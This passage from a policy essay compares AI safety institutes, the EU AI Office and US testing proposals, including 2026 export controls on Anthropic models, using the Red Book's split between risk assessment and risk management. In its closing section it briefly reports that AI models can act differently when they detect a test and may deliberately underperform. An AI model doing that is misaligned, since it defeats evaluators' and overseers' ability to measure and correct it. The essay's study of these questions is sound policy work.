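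Both accounts rely on unnamed officials, and neither gives an example of anyone changing a finding. The argument for keeping assessors close to decision-makers still has some force. A centre with $10 million and no permanent director has little influence to lose, and the 1983 committee itself worried about assessors working too far from the people they were supposed to inform. But the halt in publishing makes the critics' fear hard to test. Outsiders could compare the findings with the decision if the centre published its assessments before the White House acted on them, but without the reports they have to trust that the staff are independent.

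### The export controls of June 2026

In early June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced AI models. Participating companies may have to give the government up to 30 days of access to a model before its release. *The Fable Fiasco*, a commentary from the free-market R Street Institute, pointed out that the order expressly rules out any mandatory licence or clearance.

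Within two weeks, on 12 June, the Commerce Department directed Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to stop foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5 without American approval. The ban extended to foreign employees of American companies and to cybersecurity specialists working for allied countries. Anthropic suspended both models for all users the next day, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

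The legal basis was export control, which governments normally use to keep weapons and sensitive technology from going abroad. American officials had applied it to AI mainly by restricting sales of advanced chips. The Biden administration had added model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, to the list of controlled items, but Trump soon rescinded that rule. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, called the June action the first enforcement of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reported doubts about whether the law covers using a model, as opposed to transferring it.

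On 26 June the department relaxed the ban by allowing a list of organisations to use Mythos 5. In a letter quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*, Lutnick wrote that he had "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners. On 30 June he lifted the remaining restrictions on both models.

For eighteen days, a binding decision by the Commerce Department, which also houses CAISI, the government's main evaluator of models, determined who could use a model. The Commerce Secretary acted under an export law. CAISI gained no new power, and its agreements with companies remained voluntary. But a developer that gives the centre a model to test now knows that the centre's parent department has blocked models before. This could make companies more cooperative, or more careful about what they reveal.

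Lutnick's letter contains a conclusion about risk, that the safeguards were appropriate. To judge it, a reader would need to know what tests the government had run, what standard it had applied and whether it had considered anything besides safety. The last question matters because the administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic. The R Street Institute noted that Trump had ordered federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to loosen contract terms that barred their use for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The dispute does not show that the June directive was retaliation, but it does mean that the government could not expect people to accept the directive as purely a judgement about safety without seeing the evidence.

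Critics with very different politics concluded that the voluntary framework was no longer voluntary. The R Street Institute said the directive imposed the mandatory clearance that the executive order had disclaimed, with even less process. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning research group, called the result "de facto licensing". That may be too strong for a restriction that affected two models from one company and lasted less than three weeks. A licensing system also has published conditions that companies can try to meet. When *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) examined the framework in October, the administration had not released it, and it was unclear which models it covered. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) describes a lawsuit that Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, had already filed for information about the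 framework.

### Regulators that do their own testing

The European Union gave both jobs to one institution. Its AI Office opened in early 2024, a few months before the EU formally adopted its AI Act. The office does much of what an AI safety institute does. It has a unit for AI safety, evaluates general-purpose models and represents the EU in the international network of institutes. But Araujo and colleagues treated it as a separate kind of body because it also regulates.

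The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission, which supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act. The Commission can demand documents from a developer and, if they are not enough, evaluate the model. It can then ask the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and can fine a company that refuses. Under the Act's timetable, these enforcement powers took effect in August 2026. EU evaluators can therefore insist on access to a model, which British and American evaluators cannot do.

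The Associated Press also drew a contrast with American car safety. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars with dummies inside, analyses the results, shares them with the public and sets national safety standards. American carmakers certify for themselves that new models meet those standards, but the agency can order a recall if it later finds a dangerous defect. It also has little need to compel access, because it can buy cars from dealers.

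| Body | Who tests | Who can compel access | Who publishes | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | The institute | Not the institute; companies volunteer | The institute | Not the institute |
| CAISSI | The centre | Not the centre; companies volunteer | The centre, which has halted reports on particular systems | Not the centre; the Commerce Secretary used export controls in June 2026 |
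| EU AI Office | The office, or experts the Commission appoints | The Commission | The Commission, within confidentiality rules | The Commission |
| US car safety regulator | The regulator, alongside carmakers' own tests | The regulator, which can also buy the cars | The regulator | The regulator, by recall after sale |

The car regulator's approach suits AI only in part. Evaluators can download an open-weight model much as the regulator buys a car, but the developer cannot recall copies that others have downloaded. A company can withdraw a model that runs only on its own computers, as Anthropic did in June, but users may have already done harm with it by then. Testing before release is therefore more valuable for AI than for cars, and at that stage only the developer can provide the model.

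### Two designs from 2026

On 2 June 2026, OpenAI proposed making that access compulsory. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a research group, reviews the plan provision by provision. Under the plan, companies would have to submit their most capable models to the federal centre, then still CAISI, for evaluation before release. The centre could not block a release, and if it missed a deadline, the company could release the model.

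Khan concluded that the requirement would bind companies only as far as the centre had the staff and tools to keep up with every release. With a budget of $10 million, models might get through simply because the centre was running late. She also objected that there were no agreed methods for measuring some of the most serious dangers, including loss of control. OpenAI wanted the centre to develop these methods with the companies whose models it would measure. Nguyen and his co-authors would not allow this. They wanted the work of defining "safe" and "tested" to be funded only with money from outside the industry, though companies could pay for shared testing equipment.

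An evaluation that cannot block a release may still matter if someone else can act on the results. OpenAI's plan relied on legal liability for severe harms, but Khan found that it stated liability as a single principle and left lawmakers to work out a usable standard. Eight days later, Anthropic went further with a plan modelled on aviation safety, under which the government could block or reverse a deployment that failed its tests.

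The second design came from a memo in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026). It addressed a problem in Executive Order 14409, which gives the NSA a part in setting classified benchmarks for models' cyber capabilities and lets the agency's director decide which models meet them. The director might single out a harmless model and delay it needlessly, or miss a dangerous one, and no outside expert would be able to notice the error.

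The memo proposed that federally funded research and development centres do the testing, while the benchmarks and the final decision stayed where they were. These centres are non-profits, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, that work for government sponsors under contracts limiting their other work. The developer would give one centre access to the model, and the centre's staff would run the tests in a secure environment and keep full records. They would report that the model exceeded the threshold, that it did not, or that the result was undetermined. The NSA director would decide after reading the report. The federal government already buys cloud computing in a similar way. Outside assessors examine a service's security, and agency officials decide whether to accept the risk.

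These centres would be independent of AI companies, which could not fund them. They would be less independent of the government, since the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would pay for their work. Their reports would be classified, so the public could not check whether the director had followed them. The director would decide only whether the government asks for early access to a model and for the model to go first to selected "trusted partners", not whether the model may be released. Developers would still take part voluntarily.

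The memo estimated that the design would cost roughly $30 million to $75 million in the first year and $20 million to $50 million a year after that. Even the lowest annual figure is twice CAISSI's whole budget.

Congress has moved towards a stronger federal centre, one part of OpenAI's plan. On 25 June the House Science Committee advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte that would put the centre into law and authorise funding for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A statute would give the centre some of the protection that IRIS lacked, but would not by itself make testing compulsory.

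Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, proposed mandatory testing of advanced AI models in October. Under her framework, NIST would set standards for the models, the government and outside groups would test them continuously, and independent auditors would check that companies complied. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reported that the framework did not yet include legislative text. A committee aide said enforcement might involve civil or criminal penalties but the details would be worked out in later discussions, so the framework leaves open who could stop a model's release.

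## Whether the Red Book supports institutes that assess but do not regulate

Most of the American proposals have one body test AI models and leave the release decision to another body or to the developer. At least two writers have used the Red Book to argue about how AI oversight should divide this work, though neither was making a case for AI safety institutes.

### Who invokes the Red Book

In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) considers what should happen if the US government takes over the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at every cognitive task. She proposes a risk monitoring team within the project. The team would estimate the probability of each disaster that going ahead might cause, and would do so at set checkpoints, such as before staff start using a new model internally. A board of technical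 experts, with legal authority from Congress, would decide whether to proceed.

She draws on the 1983 report's distinction between risk assessment and risk management, and argues that blurring the two can distort the risk estimate and make people distrust it. She acknowledges that the committee did not recommend dividing the staff, because it worried about communication between them. She would divide them anyway, because the stakes of AGI are so high and because rivalry with other countries could distort the project's assessment of its own risks. Weekly meetings would keep the separate team in touch with the rest of the project.

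This departs from the Red Book less than she suggests. Her team would be a separate unit inside the organisation that makes the decisions, like the EPA's cancer group, an arrangement the committee found acceptable. Her argument therefore gives little direct support to an institute outside that organisation.

Miranda Bogen (2026), in *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?*, compares AI with toxic chemicals and radiation, whose harms can build up slowly and are hard to trace to a cause. She argues that AI policy should keep risk assessment and risk management distinct, as the Red Book did. Policymakers and companies would then have to say openly how much risk they would accept. She calls the Red Book's distinction "a hard line", which is a little too strong, since the committee thought that every assessment involved some policy choices. She recommends separating the two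 conceptually, which does not require a new organisation.

The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024) makes the closest case for the institutes themselves. It recommended making the British institute an independent technical body by statute, but not a regulator. It argued that regulatory powers would undermine the institute's trusted position and its productive relationship with industry. Reich (2025), in *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance*, similarly wrote that the American institute, where he had worked, gave information to policymakers who might make rules but made none itself.

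These are practical arguments about trust and expertise. To reach the same conclusion from the Red Book, one has to reconstruct an argument with four premises:

1. Evaluators can describe a model's risk separately from the decision to allow it.
2. Mixing the two jobs distorts both.
3. A separate body protects the assessment better than a distinction kept within one body.
4. Someone with authority will act on the findings.

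### Describing a model's risk

The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of the evidence on advanced AI, distinguishes risk assessment, which determines the level of a risk, from "risk evaluation", which compares that level with criteria for what is acceptable. This distinction is much like the one in the first premise, but it is harder to maintain once someone has to choose a test.

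Suppose evaluators test a model on 40 tasks that people could use to cause harm, such as breaking into a computer network. The government has decided to restrict any model that passes at least 50% of them. With short, simple instructions, the model passes 12 tasks, or 30%. With better instructions and repeated attempts, it passes 22, or 55%. The evaluators' choice of method therefore determines whether the government restricts the model.

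Bogen sees this problem in developers' own evaluations. When a company argues that a model is fit for release, outsiders often cannot tell how much the conclusion depended on the choice of method. Khan makes a similar point about tests of whether AI is speeding up its own development: whoever defines the benchmark also defines what counts as dangerous.

The premise holds in a weaker form. In the example, the scores of 12 and 22 are findings that anyone can check by repeating the tests. How much effort to put into prompting is a question of risk assessment policy, because it depends on which attackers the government wants to guard against. The 50% threshold belongs to risk management. Evaluators have to choose a level of effort, but they can make that choice before testing and publish it, as the Red Book committee wanted agencies to do with inference guidelines. If a guideline requires as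 much effort as a skilled criminal group would make, nobody can switch to light prompting after seeing the higher score. Evaluators can still keep the tasks secret so that developers don't train models to pass them.

A guideline should also cover the role of chance. If the 40 tasks are a random sample of many similar ones, a score of 22 is compatible with a true pass rate from about 40% to 70%. Even after everyone has agreed on the method, that range is too wide to show which side of the threshold the model is on. Nguyen and his co-authors at the Council on Foreign Relations complained that evaluators often leave such uncertainty out of their results. They thought any new standards body should say plainly that its early evaluations deserved only provisional confidence.

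Khan accepted that the companies would contribute to the published method because they have much of the expertise, but she wanted independent validation and wanted the public body to write the final version. If a method has binding consequences, she would also require public comment and reasons for each change.

### How mixing the jobs distorts them

The argument for the second premise is that assessment and policy can distort each other. According to Bogen, officials may tailor an assessment to a policy they already want, then use the assessment to make the policy look scientifically certain.

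She gives an example from nuclear regulation. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to reconsider the linear model for low doses of radiation, as part of a plan to quadruple American nuclear capacity by 2050. In 2021 the commission had rejected petitions to abandon that model. The order asserted that the model and the safety approach built on it "lack sound scientific basis", but according to Bogen it cited no supporting evidence.

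The Red Book committee accepted that a president can legitimately prefer a less cautious default where science leaves several open. But the order presented that choice as a correction of bad science while pursuing a goal for nuclear power, which is the kind of confusion the committee wanted to prevent. Because the pressure came from above the agency, a separate assessment body would have faced it too, unless the law protected its methods from the president.

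Contact between assessors and decision-makers can also improve an assessment, which is why the 2009 scheme brought managers in at the start. Suppose a regulator is considering releasing the model in the example only to approved security companies. Evaluators who know this can test whether those companies could keep outsiders from using it. Contact does harm if the regulator wants a quick release and asks the evaluators to report only the 12 passes from light prompting.

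The premise is therefore sound as a claim about influence on the results, but too broad if it also rules out any influence on the questions. A single body can have rules against ordering that a result be left out, but subtler influence is harder to prevent. Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that worry about foreign competitors could unintentionally affect how much risk her expert board tolerates.

### Separate bodies and internal units

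The Red Book committee rejected the third premise, on limited evidence. The European Union later adopted organisational separation for food safety, after crises in the 1990s damaged public confidence in its rules. A 2002 law made the new European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) responsible for risk assessment and left risk management to others. An official account published by EU Monitor calls this the law's "single biggest innovation".

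According to EFSA's *Risk Assessment Vs Risk Management*, the authority reviews existing research, while the European Commission, the member states and the European Parliament make the decisions. Risk managers also set priorities for its work, for instance when it re-evaluates food additives. This arrangement can avoid the mismatch that left many of NIOSH's recommendations unused at OSHA. EFSA shows that a separate assessor can work to a regulator's agenda, but not that its findings are less distorted than a single agency's would be. EFSA also has no laboratories and generates no new research, whereas an AI safety institute has to run new tests on a product that the developer usually controls.

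The need for access complicates the Tony Blair Institute's argument about trust. Companies may cooperate more readily with a body that cannot punish them, but that body then needs their goodwill to keep its access. Reich thought that voluntary testing served the companies' interests, because they could say they were not "grading our own homework" and might gain some protection from liability. He often worried that people would see the American institute as a safety certification agency, although it tested for only a narrow range of risks. An institute that is independent of regulators can still be under pressure to reassure the public on a company's behalf.

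Staffing is another difficulty. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) draws on nine evaluation regimes in other industries and recommends that public bodies take a direct part in the most safety-critical tests, especially those that require access to a model's inner workings. In a jurisdiction the size of the EU or the US, this might take hundreds of employees. If a government divides scarce specialists between an institute and a regulator, the regulator may be unable to judge the reports it receives. The Federation of American Scientists memo, which favours a separate assessor, concedes that adding one takes time and resources.

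A separate body does not automatically escape political control, either. The Tony Blair Institute pointed to Britain's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which was supposed to become independent but never did, and was less effective as a result. A statute could protect an institute from this control, but it could protect an assessment unit inside a regulator just as well. Hastings-Woodhouse's argument about the stakes does not settle the matter, because higher stakes make an undistorted estimate more valuable but also make it more harmful for decision-makers to misunderstand that estimate.

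A better defence of the institutes against the Red Book's criticism is that the committee objected to removing assessment from existing regulators, and neither Britain nor the United States had a regulator for advanced models. The objection would apply if either country later created one and made it rely on the institute's findings. In the example, the institute's choice of prompting method would then largely determine which models the regulator restricted, and someone politically accountable would have to answer for that choice.

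### Who acts on the findings

The 1983 committee could assume that an assessment would usually reach someone who could act on it, because the EPA, the FDA, OSHA and the Consumer Product Safety Commission all had regulatory powers. But an AI safety institute may find that a model can complete 22 of 40 dangerous tasks and have nobody to send the result to except the company that made the model.

Khan raises this objection to OpenAI's plan for compulsory testing. She writes that an evaluator that cannot withhold permission "is not really a gate", because the developer can publish the finding, explain its response and release the model anyway. She thinks disclosure and later liability can work for most of the plan, but not for the worst risks, because a court judgment cannot undo a catastrophe.

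An institute's findings can still have an effect even if it has no legal power. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025) defends voluntary testing by pointing to NIST, which has ranked facial recognition systems by accuracy since 2017. Developers submit their systems voluntarily, and buyers use the results to compare them. This works well when defects harm the buyer. A business that buys an AI model to write software has less reason to care whether the same model could help a stranger make a biological weapon, and much of the institutes' testing is for dangers of that kind.

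Another reply is that the assessor does not need regulatory power as long as somebody else has it. Anthropic's plan, set out in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, divides the roles this way. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, qualified third parties would test for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks, and for automated research that could accelerate those risks, while a government agency would have the power to block a model. OpenAI's blueprint contains a weaker measure, which would bar federal agencies from using advanced models that had not undergone a recognised safety evaluation.

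The campaign group ControlAI wants to turn the British institute into a regulator with power to enforce safety standards. The Red Book does not rule this out, because it allowed one agency to both assess and manage risk.

Governments could also require a response to an institute's recommendations without giving the institute the final decision. Hastings-Woodhouse describes the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent agency that oversees American nuclear weapons facilities. The Department of Energy must give the board access and respond to its recommendations, but does not have to accept them. A similar rule for AI would guarantee an institute access and a response, which voluntary agreements do not, though a department would still need the power to stop a release.

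### The danger of delay

Even if all four premises hold, demanding more assessment may postpone action. Bogen recounts a criticism by Ralph Nader, the American consumer advocate, who saw risk assessment as a movement towards "massive overcomplication and overabstraction". Nader thought the search for more precise numbers could become a permanent excuse not to deal with harms already obvious to the people suffering them.

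Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, found earlier calls to wait for evidence in the debates over tobacco and fossil fuels. In 1965, for example, a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". Casper and his colleagues distinguished substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it. Scientific uncertainty may justify postponing a ban on some use of AI, but it is a poor reason to postpone requirements to report incidents or document risks, because those requirements produce the missing evidence.

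Casper and his co-authors listed 15 measures of this kind, including government institutes, registration of advanced models and independent risk assessments. By their count in February 2025, Britain had an institute but none of the other 14. Without those measures, an institute depends on companies for much of its evidence, and a government can cite the institute's unfinished research as a reason to wait. The Tony Blair Institute reported in 2024 that some of the people it consulted wanted a new regulator soon, while others wanted to wait because the science was immature.

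The harm from a delay depends on what is allowed in the meantime. People keep breathing a chemical already in use while the EPA studies it. A rule that kept every new model off the market until testing was complete would shift the burden of delay to the developer. The deadline in OpenAI's plan would leave the public to bear the risk of a slow assessment. Khan suggested a time-limited extension instead of automatic release, which would give the centre more time without letting it hold up a model indefinitely. The 2009 committee's stopping rule would also help, since evaluators could stop once further tests were unlikely to change the decision.

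### How AI models differ from chemicals

In *AI-relevant regulatory precedents*, Anderson-Samways, Delaney and colleagues (2024) searched US federal agencies for case studies that could offer lessons about AI, and ranked the EPA first. It scored highly on qualities including expertise, enforcement against large companies and the use of risk assessment. But they measured several of these qualities by counting terms in regulations, and they warned that a high score did not endorse an agency's approach.

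One difference is that AI models can change faster than chemicals. Formaldehyde's chemical properties stay the same, so an assessment of it can remain useful for a long time. A developer can change a model after its evaluation, and Bogen notes that even minor changes can alter its safety. In the invented example, an update might raise the score under light prompting from 12 to 22. The old result would then no longer be useful, though a published method still would be. Hastings-Woodhouse would therefore require new reports at regular intervals, whenever training grew by a set amount, and whenever a model showed a capability on a warning list.

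AI models can also be harder for outsiders to study than chemicals. Scientists can usually obtain a chemical and repeat an experiment, even if its manufacturer hides its own results. Bogen describes how DuPont's toxicologists linked PFAS, a group of long-lasting industrial chemicals, to enlarged livers in rats around 1961. The company suppressed the evidence, and public research took decades to catch up. Outside researchers cannot examine the inner workings of a closed AI model unless its developer lets them. Models can also behave differently when they detect a test, and Hastings-Woodhouse warns that some may deliberately underperform. Methods developed for toxicology offer no protection against this because chemicals cannot do it.

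Finally, regulators of chemicals had some records of past harm, though these were sparse in 1983. AI researchers can study harms that have already occurred, such as discrimination by hiring software, but they have no comparable record of catastrophes caused by advanced models, and Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that nobody has a well-established way to forecast them. A lack of past disasters is weak evidence of safety. Casper and colleagues illustrate this with the space shuttle Challenger, which completed nine missions before it was destroyed on its tenth. An institute that estimates the risk of AI catastrophes has to rely heavily on its own assumptions, which makes it harder to treat its work as purely scientific advice.
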